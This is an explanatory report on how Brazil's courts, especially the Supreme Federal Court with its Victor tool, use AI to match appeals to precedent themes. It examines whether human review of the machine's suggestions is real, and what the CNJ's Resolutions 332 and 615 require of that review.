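# Human review of AI triage in Brazil's courts: is it real, and how can one tell?

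## Why Brazil's courts sort cases by machine, and what rubber-stamping means

Courts across Brazil use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort incoming cases, match appeals with precedents and, more recently, draft decisions. In human review, a court employee or judge looks at the machine's output and accepts, changes or rejects it. The Supreme Federal Court (Supremo Tribunal Federal, or STF), which decides constitutional questions, has a sorting tool called Victor. Lower courts have many others.

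The public case for these tools rests on the promise that people stay in charge. Edson Fachin repeated that promise in June 2026 at the launch of Atalaia, an AI platform for spotting abusive litigation nationwide. Fachin presides over both the STF and the National Council of Justice (Conselho Nacional de Justiça, or CNJ), which regulates court administration. According to Brasil 247's *Fachin defende uso de IA no Judiciário* (2026), he presented AI as an aid that would not replace judges. Flávio Dino, another STF justice, is unconvinced. In a post that Mac Cord reported in *STF fecha 2025 com o menor volume de processos em duas décadas* (2026), Dino wrote that mass use of AI in the justice system negates the core of constitutionalism, "even if supposedly under human supervision". With the word "supposedly", Dino makes a factual accusation that may be true of only some courts, and someone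 with the right records could check which ones.

### The caseload

Brazil began 2026 with 75,011,830 pending cases, by the CNJ figures that Brasil 247 cites. The stock is shrinking: the same series gives 84.4 million for 2023 and 79.1 million for 2024. (The summary of the CNJ's *Justiça em Números 2025* (2025) has 80.6 million for the end of 2024, so the two counts do not quite agree.)

The number of new cases has grown faster than the number of judges. *Morosidade é desafio para o Judiciário* (Campos, 2026), citing a legal yearbook, reports about 40.7 million new cases in 2025 against 25.3 million in 2009, a rise of 61%, while the number of judges rose 18%, to 16,108. The CNJ counts more judges, 18,748 at the end of 2024. Depending on the count, each judge has between 4,000 and 4,700 pending cases. The CNJ compares its own figures with a European average of 145. Part of the gap comes from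 tax-collection suits, which stay in Brazilian courts for years, but the caseload is heavy even without them.

The STF has a different problem, because its backlog is small but its intake is large. According to its statistical report, *Prestação Jurisdicional*, the court received 41,084 cases in the first half of 2025, which would make about 82,000 over a full year. Yet Mac Cord reported that it ended 2025 with only 21,062 cases pending, down from a peak of 150,001 in 2006. The court therefore has to dispose of cases about as fast as they arrive, and somebody has to decide very early what kind of case each one is.

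Most of that early work concerns appeals. The court received 25,892 of them in those six months, more than 4,300 a month. The Presidency (the office of the court's president) registered 24,694 cases in that time, nearly all of them appeals, and screened them to see whether they qualified for a hearing. Only 7,006 appeals went to the other justices.

### What happens to one appeal

An extraordinary appeal asks the STF to decide a constitutional question. Since a constitutional amendment of 2004 and a statute of 2006, the question must also have "general repercussion", meaning that it matters economically, politically, socially or legally to people other than the two sides. Under the Constitution, the court can refuse an appeal on this ground only if two-thirds of the justices vote to refuse it.

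When the court takes up such a question, it gives it a number. The numbered question is called a theme, and the court's answer, called the thesis, governs all appeals that raise the same point. A list of decided themes from the state court of Bahia, the TJBA (2026), includes Theme 372, which concerns whether two federal levies, PIS and COFINS, apply to the financial revenue of financial institutions. The thesis is that gross operating revenue from such an institution's typical business belongs in the tax base. The list also gives the code that court staff use to lift the stay on a waiting case.

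Suppose a driver for a ride-hailing app sues the platform, arguing that she is its employee. She loses in the labour courts and files an extraordinary appeal. The STF has a real theme on this question, number 1291, and Campos notes that its outcome will govern thousands of similar cases. The court scheduled the case for June 2026 but postponed it.

If the driver's appeal matches Theme 1291, the STF does not weigh her case separately. The appeal goes back to the court it came from and waits until the STF fixes a thesis. Under the Code of Civil Procedure, the judges who ruled against her must then reconsider their ruling if the thesis contradicts it, and her appeal ends if the thesis agrees with it. A match can also end an appeal without any wait, because some themes record that the STF found no general repercussion in the question. The STF made that finding on 13 questions in the first half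 of 2025.

Suspended cases can wait a long time. In April 2025 Justice Gilmar Mendes suspended all pending cases on *pejotização*, the practice of hiring workers as one-person companies instead of as employees, until the STF decided the matter under general repercussion (Correio Braziliense, 2025). More than a year later, according to the legal news site Justiça em Foco (2026), he lifted the suspension for trial courts and regional labour courts.

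If the driver's appeal matches no theme, somebody has to consider it on its own and decide whether it meets the formal requirements, whether it raises a constitutional question, and whether that question deserves a new theme. She gets a decision about her own case, but her odds of winning are poor. In the first half of 2025, the STF overturned the lower court's decision in 6.2% of appeals. For appeals that the lower court had already refused to send up, which are the great majority, the figure was 2.6%.

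Suppose instead that the driver never claimed to be an employee. The platform blocked her account without explanation, and she argues that it had a constitutional duty to give her a chance to defend herself. Her petition is full of the same words as the employment cases, such as "driver," "platform," "app" and "contract." If the machine wrongly suggests Theme 1291 and the reviewer confirms it, her appeal waits, perhaps for years, for the answer to a question her case does not raise. The Code of Civil Procedure lets her point out the difference and ask for her case to proceed, but her lawyer has to notice the mistake first and think it worth the effort.

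The opposite mistake is a missed match. An employment claim that belongs under Theme 1291 proceeds separately, which takes up the court's time, and the driver may get a different result from thousands of people in her position. She has no reason to complain if that result favours her.

Either way, the stakes multiply because each theme applies to many cases. The 26 themes that the STF decided on the merits in the first half of 2025 released 82,797 cases that had been waiting in other courts, or about 3,200 per theme. Mac Cord attributes the decline in the STF's own backlog, which had already fallen to 45,245 cases by 2017, largely to general repercussion. But when an appeal goes back to a lower court to wait for a thesis, it leaves the STF's backlog even though the appellant's case is still undecided.

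The number of appeals and themes makes software attractive. The numbering of themes has passed 1,291, and 137 of them were awaiting judgment in mid-2025. Matching by hand means comparing each of 4,300 appeals a month with more than a thousand legal questions, many of them similar. Software can propose a match in seconds. Its mistakes could go unnoticed, however, because nearly all appeals fail anyway. A driver's appeal that fails under the wrong theme looks the same in the statistics as one that fails under the right theme, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the sorting is accurate.

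### The courts, and who regulates them

The constitutional amendment that introduced general repercussion also created the CNJ. The council oversees the courts' administration, finances and discipline and collects their statistics, but it does not decide lawsuits. Its resolutions bind the courts. Two of them deal with AI, Resolution 332 of 2020 and its 2025 replacement, Resolution 615. The council also keeps Sinapses, a registry of court AI systems.

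The CNJ lists 27 state courts, 6 federal regional courts, 24 regional labour courts, 27 electoral courts and 3 state military courts. It also lists four superior courts above them. The Superior Court of Justice (Superior Tribunal de Justiça, or STJ) matters most here because it has the last word on federal law that raises no constitutional question. The STJ received more than 508,000 cases in 2025, several times the STF's intake, and decided more than 781,000.

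The STF is not on that list because, according to the CNJ's summary, it is not subject to the council. The legal basis is ADI 3.367, a ruling of 13 April 2005 in which the STF rejected a challenge to the council's creation and defined the limits of its powers. The law journal article *Concorrência institucional no Judiciário* quotes the ruling's official summary. The council has authority only over judges and bodies that rank below the STF. It "has no competence over the STF and its justices", and the STF can review the council's acts.

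The same person presides over the CNJ and the STF, yet the council's rules on AI in other courts do not bind the STF. A CNJ resolution that requires human review applies to a state court in Bahia and to the STJ, but not to Victor, the STF's AI tool. Nor can the council oblige the STF to register a tool or answer a survey. The STF can choose to follow the same rules, but if it does, the evidence has to come from the STF itself.

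### What makes a review real

Triage means sorting incoming cases by type, subject or applicable precedent before anyone decides them. Matching the driver's appeal to Theme 1291 is an example. The person who checks the match is usually an analyst, a court employee who is not a judge. An override occurs when the analyst changes or rejects the machine's suggestion.

Rubber-stamping means approving suggestions without the scrutiny that would catch the wrong ones. How often an analyst accepts suggestions doesn't by itself show whether this is happening. An analyst who accepts every suggestion for a week may have reviewed them properly, if they were all right. Another may override dozens and still miss the wrong ones, by correcting trivial details or changing matches that were already correct.

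People rubber-stamp for ordinary reasons such as haste, boredom and a full queue. A less obvious reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other available information shows that it is wrong. It can affect even a careful person who is in no hurry. For example, an analyst who sees "Theme 1291" on the screen may open the driver's petition expecting an employment claim, find a driver, a platform and a contract, and stop reading before the page about the blocked account. Reading the petition before seeing the suggestion might have helped this analyst, while more time might not have helped much.

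Arguments about court AI often go wrong because "human review" can mean two things. It can mean that a human signs the decision, which is easy to verify and has some value, because it puts the decision in the name of someone with the power to make it and gives the losing side someone to hold responsible. It can also mean that the human's check corrects some of the machine's sorting errors, but a signature is no evidence of that. Suppose an analyst signs off every match in each of two courts. In one, the analyst notices the blocked account and removes the driver's appeal from Theme 1291. In the other, the analyst just clicks "confirm". An auditor who asks only whether a human approved the final classification will pass both courts.

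For the check to change outcomes, the reviewer needs enough time to reach the part of the file where the error shows. The reviewer also needs the petition itself and the exact wording of the theme, since a summary written by the same machine may repeat the mistake. Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to change the match, and to have the change take effect, without a superior's permission.

The reviewer also needs an incentive to disagree. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a written justification, and the office counts cases closed per day, a sensible employee will agree whenever the suggestion looks plausible. A wrong match harms the driver but has no consequences for the analyst.

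An outsider can ask a court about all of these conditions, and if one is missing, there is good reason to doubt the review. Even if all are met, the review may still fail, because a well-informed analyst with enough time and full authority can still overlook the blocked account. The remaining condition is that reviewers do catch errors, which no rule or job description can show. Someone has to compare what the reviewers approved with the right answers, and those answers must come from a source independent of both the machine and the reviewer.

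## Who checks Victor's suggestions at the Supreme Federal Court

When an appeal reaches the STF, Victor suggests a theme for it. A court analyst accepts or rejects the suggestion, a second team reviews the draft decision, and the court's president signs it. This account comes from the court and from people who have worked there, so it describes how the process is supposed to work. It is harder to establish whether it works that way when the court is busy.

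### What the court set out to build

The STF and the University of Brasília started Victor at the end of 2017, when Justice Cármen Lúcia presided over the court. It is named after Victor Nunes Leal, a justice of the 1960s who organised the court's case law into short numbered statements. Expectations were high. *O sistema Victor e a abertura institucional do Supremo Tribunal Federal*, a master's dissertation (Coelho, 2025), reports that the newspaper Estadão called the tool "the 12th justice" of the eleven-member court. In December 2018 the legal news site JOTA reported that Victor could recognise 27 themes and would return matching appeals to the lower courts automatically. On that basis, it would have disposed of 10,000 of the 80,000 appeals that arrived in 2017. JOTA added that in some cases Victor took five seconds to do work that took staff more than half an hour.

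The agreement between the court and the university was more modest. It provided for software to help the staff who analyse incoming appeals identify the related themes. The STF now describes Victor in much the same way and no longer mentions automatic returns.

It is unclear when Victor went into use. Miranda (2025), in *Admissibilidade do recurso extraordinário no Supremo Tribunal Federal*, gives December 2020. He knew the system first-hand as an adviser, from 2018 to 2022, on the court's project to reorganise the screening of appeals. But he also quotes a court news item from August 2021 that described Victor as not yet definitively in operation. The conversion of scanned pages into text clearly did begin in December 2020. Reports from 2018 of what Victor could "already" do probably described a prototype.

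### Scanned pages become text

The appeal from the driver whose platform blocked her account reaches the court as PDF files that contain her petition, the rulings against her and the evidence. Some pages may be scans with stamps, stains and handwriting. Software converts the images into text by optical character recognition (OCR), without any action by court staff. By May 2021, the STF had converted more than 10 million pages, according to the court news that Miranda quotes.

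A bad scan can remove words or a whole page from the text. In a set of 339,478 pages from STF appeals that researchers later used to train a classifier, about one page in ten had an image but no text. Some of those pages may have been blank. But if the page about the blocked account has no text, the software has to suggest a theme for the driver's appeal without it. An analyst can still read the page in the original scan, provided there is some reason to look for it.

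### Sorting the documents

The software next finds where each document begins and ends and labels it. The labels matter because, as Coelho explains, Victor is designed to base its theme suggestion on five types of document: the first judgment, the ruling on appeal, court orders, the extraordinary appeal, and the further appeal that a party files when the lower court refuses to send an extraordinary appeal up. If the software labels the driver's petition as "other", the matching may start without the best statement of her argument.

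Two papers from the project show how well the early software did this. For *Document classification using a Bi-LSTM to unclog Brazil's supreme court* (Braz, Silva and colleagues, 2018), four specialist lawyers labelled 6,814 documents by hand, using the five types and a sixth class for everything else. The researchers then trained a neural network that processes a document's words in sequence, both forwards and backwards. They gave it only the first 1,000 words or symbols, about one page, because the first page usually reveals the document's type and OCR took a second per page.

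They trained the network on 70% of the documents, used 20% to adjust it and kept 10% for the test. It labelled 574 of the 682 test documents correctly, or 84%. Its average F1 score was also 84%. F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of documents with a given label that deserve it, and recall is the share of documents deserving the label that get it:

$$F_1 = 2 \cdot \frac{\text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

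The test set contained 63 extraordinary appeals, the documents in which appellants set out the constitutional question. The network found 44 of them, a recall of 70%. It labeled 57 documents as extraordinary appeals, so its precision was 77%. This gives an F1 of 73%, the lowest of the six classes. The network labeled most of the missed appeals as appeals against a refusal, which is a small error because Victor uses both types, but it labeled five as "other", which is a more serious error.

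The second paper, *Sequence-aware multimodal page classification of Brazilian legal documents* (Luz de Araujo, de Almeida and colleagues, 2022), classified single pages instead of whole documents. The researchers used 6,510 appeals, averaging 52 pages each. Inside pages are difficult to classify because they lack the headings and titles of a first page. So the researchers combined the text of each page with its image and its place in the file, since a page that follows the opening of a petition is probably part of that petition.

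The average F1 across the six classes was 77.0% with text alone and about 31% with images alone. Combining text and images raised it to 77.9%, and adding the order of the pages brought the best system to 79.4%, only 2.4 points above text alone.

The same system scored 95% when the researchers weighted each class by its number of pages. That weighted average mostly reflects the "other" class, which is easy to get right and contained about nine pages in ten. A program that labelled every page "other" would have scored 84% on the weighted measure and 16% on the plain average. The best system scored only 61% on pages of appeals against a refusal, which make up most of the STF's appeals.

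The researchers produced these scores before tools such as ChatGPT existed. The university has since left the project, and the STF may have replaced the models. The scores also measure only how well the models sorted documents. A program could label every page of the driver's file correctly and still suggest the wrong theme, because an employment claim and a complaint about a blocked account can come in the same types of document.

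### From the documents to a theme

To suggest a theme, Victor compares the text of a new appeal with patterns that it extracted from earlier appeals whose themes were known. It writes nothing. (Miranda lists it among the court's generative AI tools, but that is a mistake, since it only picks labels from a fixed list.)

By Miranda's count, Victor covers about 30 of more than 1,400 themes, or roughly 2%, which is only slightly more than the 27 it covered in 2018. The developers chose themes that came up often, so Victor can help with a much larger share of appeals, which JOTA estimated at about an eighth in 2018. For all other themes, an analyst has to match the appeal to a theme without a suggestion.

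The wording of the driver's petition may lead Victor to suggest Theme 1291, but only if that theme is on the list. If it is not, Victor can offer only the wrong theme or none for a driver who really does claim to be an employee, and the analyst has to find the right one.

Victor's suggestion is ready as soon as the petition enters STF Digital, the court's electronic case system, so it normally exists before the analyst has read anything. This order is convenient, but it is also the one most likely to produce automation bias.

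### The people who check

The analyst works in the Secretariat for the Management of Precedents, which the court created in 2020 to receive and classify appeals. Miranda, who helped to design the process, describes a series of electronic forms. One covers formal requirements, and another covers the match with a theme, the step where Victor's suggestion is used. The analyst can look at the case file as well as the suggestion, and records on the form which documents he or she examined and the result.

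The system uses the answers to select a standard draft that the Presidency's advisers wrote in advance for that kind of case. This step uses ordinary rules and no AI. If the analyst confirms Theme 1291 for the driver, the system brings up a draft that returns her appeal to the lower court. A draft written for every appeal under Theme 1291 would not mention a blocked account, so nobody can find the error by reading the draft alone.

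The completed form creates a task for a team of advisers in the Presidency, who continue the analysis and review the draft. Canalli (2026), who used to head the STF's AI office, also says in *Entrevista com o Professor Rodrigo Canalli sobre o uso da inteligência artificial* that two teams review every suggestion Victor makes. He presumably means the secretariat and the Presidency's advisers.

The appeal then reaches its first judge, the president of the court. The president can reject the appeal, return it to the lower court under a theme, pass it to another justice, or ask the full court whether it raises a new question of general repercussion. In mid-2018, about 45% of appeals still went straight to the other justices. The court found that the justices upheld the lower court's refusal in 99.4% of appeals against a refusal, and in 2020 it changed its rules to send nearly all such appeals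 to the president first. By 2022, more than 90% of appeals went through the Presidency.

The STF does not appear to have announced any change to Victor's role in 2026. Miranda's description dates from December 2025. Canalli's interview was published in 2026 but stemmed from an event in November 2024, so it provides little evidence of Victor's current role.

Even a careful analyst can be misled by the thesis itself. Coelho cites the law professor Fausto Santos de Morais, who points out that a thesis may leave out facts on which the ruling depended. In 2019 the STF upheld a law that allowed the ritual sacrifice of animals in religions of African origin. Experts had told the court that the animals did not suffer and that worshippers ate the meat, and most of the justices took both facts into account. The thesis mentions neither. An analyst who compares a new petition with the wording of that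 thesis could approve a match that the ruling does not support, and software trained on such matches would keep suggesting them.

### What the driver can do about a wrong theme

Suppose both teams miss the error and the president signs an order that returns the driver's appeal under Theme 1291. A party can normally ask a group of justices to review a single justice's decision by filing an internal appeal within 15 working days. But the STF has often treated the return of a case under a theme as a procedural step that the parties cannot appeal. Miranda explains that once the president signs such an order, the system publishes it and sends the file to the lower court automatically, so the driver's case may have left Brasília before her lawyer reads the order.

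She then has to ask the lower court to let her case proceed, under Article 1.037 of the Code of Civil Procedure. The other side has five days to respond. If the judge refuses, she can appeal only within that court.

Her position is worse if the STF has already decided the theme and the lower court uses the thesis to end her appeal. Article 1.030 again gives her an internal appeal in the lower court, but this time she cannot use the ordinary route to the STF to challenge the refusal. Once she has exhausted the ordinary appeals, she can file a *reclamação*, a complaint directly to the STF, arguing that the lower court misapplied the thesis. By then she has argued the same point at least twice, although the analyst could have corrected the mistake with a different entry on a form.

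A missed match is easier to repair than a wrong one. If nobody notices that an employment claim belongs under Theme 1291, and the appeal has no other defect, it goes to another justice, whose staff can still spot the theme and send the case back. An appeal wrongly matched to a theme leaves the STF without that second look. If a lower court corrects the mistake, the analyst who made it will not find out unless somebody reports it to the STF.

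### What the STF told Coelho

The most detailed official account of Victor's current use is a set of short answers from the court's technology department, which Coelho obtained on 11 June 2025. He had sent the court eleven questions on 5 May and then two reminders. The Presidency then referred him to the court's ombudsman, and he submitted the questions again.

| What Coelho asked | What the STF answered |
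|---|---|
| Is Victor fully deployed? | Yes. The units that use it may decide to add functions. |
| Does the University of Brasília still work on it? | No. |
| How long does it take to match an appeal with a theme? | It suggests themes as soon as the petition enters STF Digital. |
| How accurate is it? | Accuracy varies by theme. For the themes with the most incoming appeals, it is around 90%. |
| How does the court check the accuracy? | Users with legal expertise "do the curation". |
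| Can someone correct a wrong match? | The tool only suggests. The analyst must verify whether the appeal fits the theme. |
| Who can revise the underlying data? | The multidisciplinary team that uses the tool. |
| What has the court gained besides speed? | Better quality and balance in the assignment of themes. |
| Can Victor detect its own weaknesses? | It automatically switches off themes that seldom come in. Users help to identify performance problems. |
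| Could someone audit the whole system? | The court's leadership can order the code opened for an audit. The court keeps the inferences. |
| Does the public get a regular report on gains and failures? | No, because Victor only suggests themes, and analysts and technicians supervise their assignment. The same goes for the court's other AI tools. |

The reply's only figure, 90%, came without a sample size, a period or a definition of a correct match. Canalli puts Victor's accuracy at "above 80%". The two figures are compatible if Victor does better on frequent themes than on the rest, but they may also come from different years or methods. Canalli notes that it is hard for a court to establish the right answers for testing a system, because legal language is ambiguous and courts disagree with one another. If the legal experts who do the curation are also the analysts who accept or reject the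 suggestions, the 90% might measure how often they agree with Victor rather than how often it is right.

The answer about weaknesses is odd, because Victor switches off a theme when few appeals raise it, so a frequent theme on which it does badly would stay on. Coelho worries about people whose appeals raise a switched-off theme, since the court does not tell them which themes these are. They may not be worse off, because an analyst who gets no suggestion has to read the appeal with an open mind. But an empty field could mean either that Victor found no match or that it no longer looks for that theme, and an analyst who confuses the two may miss a match that any attentive reader would have found.

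The court's reason for publishing no report is the weakest part of its reply. If Victor only makes suggestions, an appellant's protection depends entirely on the people who check them, and the public needs to know how well they do it. Coelho asks who supervises the supervisors, and the reply doesn't answer. The court seems to have most of what it would need to find out how well the analysts check Victor's suggestions, because it has kept Victor's inferences and the analysts' forms record their conclusions.

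Coelho also doubts that Victor saves as much time as the court hoped. If an analyst must verify each suggestion, people still do the work that the tool was supposed to take over, and the court now needs technical staff as well. JOTA's comparison of five seconds with half an hour leaves out the time spent checking. An analyst might save some of that half hour by starting from a good suggestion, but one who saved nearly all of it probably would not have really read the file.

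All of this rests on one written reply, with no follow-up questions, and Coelho warns against taking it as the whole truth about Victor. The technology department can say whether the system stores its inferences, but it is a less reliable source on how closely an analyst in another department reads a petition.

### RAFA 2030 and VitórIA

The STF told Coelho that staff supervise its other AI tools in the same way. The stakes differ between tools. RAFA 2030 labels cases by UN Sustainable Development Goal, and staff confirm the labels. Canalli puts its accuracy above 90%. A wrong label makes a statistic less accurate but shouldn't affect anyone's case.

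VitórIA, which the court launched in May 2023, has more influence on what happens to an appeal. It compares the texts of selected documents and groups similar cases. Staff can use the groups to handle cases together or find earlier work on the same question. The tool automatically adds new cases to existing groups. Canalli, who worked on VitórIA, says it has also helped the court spot questions that later became themes.

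VitórIA doesn't have Victor's short list of themes, so it can pick up a dispute that nobody has numbered yet. But it groups cases by similarity of wording, so it could make the same mistake with the driver. The analyst would then have to notice that one case in a large group does not belong there. (The court's newest tool, MARIA, drafts text and raises other problems.)

### Analysts and ministers

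At the STF, an analyst is the first person to accept or reject Victor's suggestion, although people who worry about AI in the courts usually ask whether judges rubber-stamp its output. The president of the court gets a draft that has already passed through two teams. The suggestion therefore reaches the president as a colleague's finding, and the president may not know whether Victor or the analyst first identified the theme.

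The court's statements have made it unclear who checks Victor's suggestions. In 2021 it said that the justices always validate or confirm Victor's suggestion when they consider the case. In 2025 it told Coelho that checking the match is the analyst's job. Both statements can be true, since they refer to different acts. The analyst compares a petition with a theme, while the president approves a decision, possibly relying on the advisers' work.

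An analyst may therefore check every match carefully while the president signs the drafts without reading them. The president may also read every draft and still miss an error the analyst missed, because the error isn't visible in the standard text. Signing unread drafts would be serious, but it is a problem of delegation to staff that courts had long before they used software.

The advisers in between could catch the analyst's errors, and Miranda offers some evidence that they do more than forward the analyst's work. After the reform, appeals in which the first team had found no defect also went to the Presidency, and Miranda says the advisers reached a different result in most of them, though he gives no numbers. In those cases, the advisers found grounds to stop appeals that the first team would have let through. The driver needs them to correct the opposite error, when the first team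 wrongly stops an appeal, and Miranda does not report how often they do that.

The reform may even have made such a rescue less likely. Under the old system, staff attached a certificate naming a theme or a defect, and the Presidency's team then analysed the appeal again from the start. A second reader who does this is more likely to find the page about the blocked account than one who opens a completed form with "Theme 1291" already on it. Miranda regards the repeated analysis as wasted effort, and for most appeals he is probably right.

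## What the rules require of the human reviewer

An analyst who removes the driver's appeal from Theme 1291 is using a power that the CNJ has protected since 2020. Its rules do not bind the STF, but other courts also match appeals with themes. The driver files her extraordinary appeal with the labour court that ruled against her, and that court screens it before it can go to the STF. If that court uses a tool like Victor, the CNJ's rules apply in full.

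### The rules of 2020

Brazil had no specific rules on court AI before the CNJ's *Resolução nº 332, de 21 de agosto de 2020* (2020). Article 17 required the software to let "internal users", a category that includes staff as well as judges, review both a proposed decision and the data behind it, without being bound by the proposal. Article 19 required tools that help prepare judicial decisions to permit supervision by the judge in charge. Courts also had to choose techniques for these tools mainly for how well they explained the steps to a result.

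These duties concerned what the software made possible, so a tool with an edit button and a decent explanation complied even if nobody used either. Article 18 came closer to addressing what reviewers actually did. It required courts to tell the public that a competent authority always examines the system's proposals, but it did not require them to show that this was true.

The CNJ was stricter about breaches. Anyone responsible for developing or using AI against the rules faced investigation and, where appropriate, punishment. Courts also had to report all "adverse events", although the CNJ neither defined the term nor set a deadline for reporting them.

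### How Resolution 615 replaced them

The CNJ replaced its 2020 rules, Resolution 332, with *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025), acknowledging in the preamble that generative AI had made the old rules look dated. The council approved the new text on 18 February 2025 and published it in the official gazette on 14 March. It took effect 120 days later, in July 2025, when Resolution 332 lapsed. Courts had twelve months from publication to adapt the tools they already used, so the deadline fell in March 2026, only eight months after the new duties began.

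An early draft of the resolution from the CNJ (2024) called for human participation and supervision at every stage of a tool's development and use. A later draft from the CNJ (2025), dated December 2024, added an exception for auxiliary tools that automate "merely accessory or procedural" services and for tools that support decisions. The exception is now in Article 2. Taken literally, it exempts almost every AI tool in a Brazilian court, since almost all of them either automate procedure or support decisions.

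The exception in Article 2 probably weakens human supervision less than it seems to, because that article lists the foundations of the policy, while the specific duties come later and mostly lack the exception. Article 3 also calls for supervision that is "effective, periodic and adequate". But the same article lets courts adjust supervision to a tool's risk and degree of automation, so a court that wanted to supervise its sorting software lightly could cite both this provision and the exception.

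### The power to disagree

Article 10 bans tools that do not allow people to revise their results. It also bans tools that make the user absolutely dependent on the result, "without the possibility of alteration or revision". Under this wording, an analyst who always follows the tool out of habit may be dependent on it in the ordinary sense, but the tool is legal as long as the analyst could have changed the result.

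Article 32 gives internal users the right to correct the machine's output and to see the premises and method behind it. For the analyst with the driver's appeal, that could mean a screen that highlights the passages that led the system to suggest Theme 1291. If the highlights stopped before the page about the blocked account, the analyst would have a reason to read it. However, the CNJ does not specify what form the explanation must take, and elsewhere in the resolution it requires explanations only where they are technically possible.

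Under Article 34, court systems must *require* human supervision and allow the competent judge to modify anything the AI produces, "whenever applicable". In 2020 they only had to permit supervision. This is an advance, because software that sends the driver's appeal back without waiting for anyone would now break the rule even if it had an edit button. But a system can meet the requirement just by making somebody click "confirm" before it proceeds.

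The rules give the analyst the authority to disagree and a claim to the necessary material, but no article sets a minimum time per case or deals with offices that make it easier to agree than to disagree. Article 32 protects the analyst's final say against the software, but not against a supervisor who wants cases cleared quickly. The CNJ's closest provision on automation bias is in Article 3, which requires courts to train judges and staff in the risks of automation and the critical analysis of AI results.

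### Stricter wording for generated text

The council's most demanding language is in Articles 19 and 20, which cover large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. The articles apply whether the court buys the tool or a judge subscribes to it privately. The tool may not decide cases on its own. The judge must guide, interpret, verify and review its work, and remains fully responsible for the decision and the information in it.

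These two articles don't cover a tool like Victor, because it writes nothing. A judge who asks a chatbot to draft an order in the driver's case has an explicit duty to verify the draft, but an analyst who accepts a theme from Victor is bound only by the general rules on supervision, even though the theme may determine the outcome of the appeal before anyone drafts anything.

Article 19 also lets judges choose whether to mention in a decision that generative AI helped to write it, but the court's internal system must log the use automatically for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA* (Queiroz, 2026) describes a manual from the judges' school of Rio de Janeiro that interprets the article the same way. *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026) reports from CNJ data that only 5.5% of judges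 systematically disclose their use of AI.

Courts can require more, as the state court of Amazonas did in July 2026 when it made judges and staff declare AI use in decisions and in work that influences their content. Those who fail to declare it risk a warning or disciplinary proceedings (Júnior, 2026, *Uso de IA na justiça do Amazonas precisará ser declarado*). The court exempts uses it considers merely instrumental, such as translation, text correction and the drafting of routine procedural orders. The last exemption could matter to someone like the driver. If a court treats the return of an appeal under a theme as a procedural step, as the STF often does, it might exempt the order that does the harm.

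The log and the declaration record that a machine took part, but they show little about the human review. An auditor also needs to know what the machine proposed and what the person changed.

### Is theme matching high-risk?

An annex to the CNJ's Resolution 615 classifies permitted AI tools as low-risk or high-risk according to their purpose. The annex does not mention theme matching, which could fall under an entry on either list. Entry BR2, on the low-risk list, covers detecting relevant binding precedents, as long as the tool does not replace human evaluation of cases. Entry AR4, on the high-risk list, covers "conclusive judgments" on how a legal rule or precedent applies to a specific set of facts.

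A court that wanted to classify a tool like Victor as low-risk would have a good argument. The tool detects themes, which are a kind of binding precedent, by comparing the wording of a new petition with earlier ones. It makes no finding about what happened to the driver, and its suggestion is not a conclusion, because the analyst can reject it. BR1, another low-risk entry, covers software that classifies and groups cases under human supervision. Even if the decision to apply Theme 1291 is a high-risk activity, entry BR5 classifies tasks that merely prepare for such an activity as low-risk.

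The first argument for the high-risk class comes from the sentence that introduces the list, which covers tools that perform the listed activities *or support the user* in performing them. A tool can therefore fall under AR4 even if a person always makes the final decision. This also limits how broadly BR5 can be read. If every suggestion that precedes a human decision counted as mere preparation, AR4 would cover hardly any tools.

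Suggesting that an appeal belongs under Theme 1291 applies a precedent to a particular case, and a fact about the driver's case can make the suggestion wrong. Reporting that Theme 1291 exists and concerns ride-hailing drivers is only a search result. The difference between finding a precedent and applying it is clear in a textbook but harder to see on the analyst's screen.

Whether BR2 or AR4 applies should probably depend on the tool's design. BR2 fits software that shows several possible themes, with the passages that support each, and leaves the analyst to work out which one fits, if any. If the software enters a single theme and one confirmation then brings up a ready-made order, it has largely applied the theme itself, and AR4 is the better description. The process at the STF looks closer to the second kind. A court with a similar process would probably still choose BR2, because that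 entry expressly mentions precedents and requires less work.

The choice affects several duties:

| Duty | Low-risk tool | High-risk tool |
|---|---|---|
| Let users correct the output | Yes | Yes |
| Label AI products in the system's logs | Yes | Yes |
| Register the tool in Sinapses | Before it goes into use | Before development begins |
| Record the degree of human supervision | No | Yes |
| Keep automatic logs that allow checks of accuracy | No | Yes, where technically possible |
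| Assess the impact on fundamental rights and publish the conclusions | Only if the CNJ's AI committee orders it | Yes |
| Check the tool after launch | Periodic monitoring and review | Regular audits and continuous monitoring |
| Use private or external language models for the task | Allowed, with conditions | Banned |

The record of supervision and the accuracy logs, both required by Article 13, matter most for judging whether review is real. The impact assessment under Article 14 would also help. Where possible, the court must involve the public in preparing the assessment and let representatives of the bar association, the prosecutors and the public defenders follow the work.

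BR2 also treats a tool as low-risk only if it doesn't replace human evaluation. If analysts confirm every theme without reading the petition, the tool has in practice replaced their evaluation and no longer qualifies. A court therefore needs to know how its analysts use the tool before it can be sure of the class. But it normally chooses the class during testing or, for low-risk tools, when the tool first goes into use, and by then analysts have used it very little. After choosing the low-risk class, the court has no specific duty to record how much supervision takes place. Article 11 does require courts to check periodically that a low-risk tool still belongs in its class, and a court could use that check to examine what its analysts do.

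Barboza and Buss (2026) argue in *Quem decide o que o juiz vê?* that decisive stages of judging still escape control, even though the CNJ now regulates the risks of AI. Theme matching is a plausible example because it happens early, looks clerical, and determines what question the judge will think the case is about.

### Who can overrule a court's classification

The court that develops or buys a tool assesses its risk. The National Committee on Artificial Intelligence of the Judiciary, which the CNJ created through Resolution 615, sets the criteria for that assessment. The committee can also move a tool to another risk class and order an impact assessment.

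The committee started slowly. The CNJ's *Portaria nº 270 de 27 de agosto de 2025* (2025) named its members about six weeks after the resolution took effect. Minutes from the CNJ (2025) record a meeting on 30 September at which the members introduced themselves and the chair presented a work plan. By then, more than half of the twelve months for adapting existing tools had passed. Further minutes from the CNJ (2025) show that in December the committee concluded that poor integration and standardisation among courts was holding back coordinated progress, and stressed the need for national instruments.

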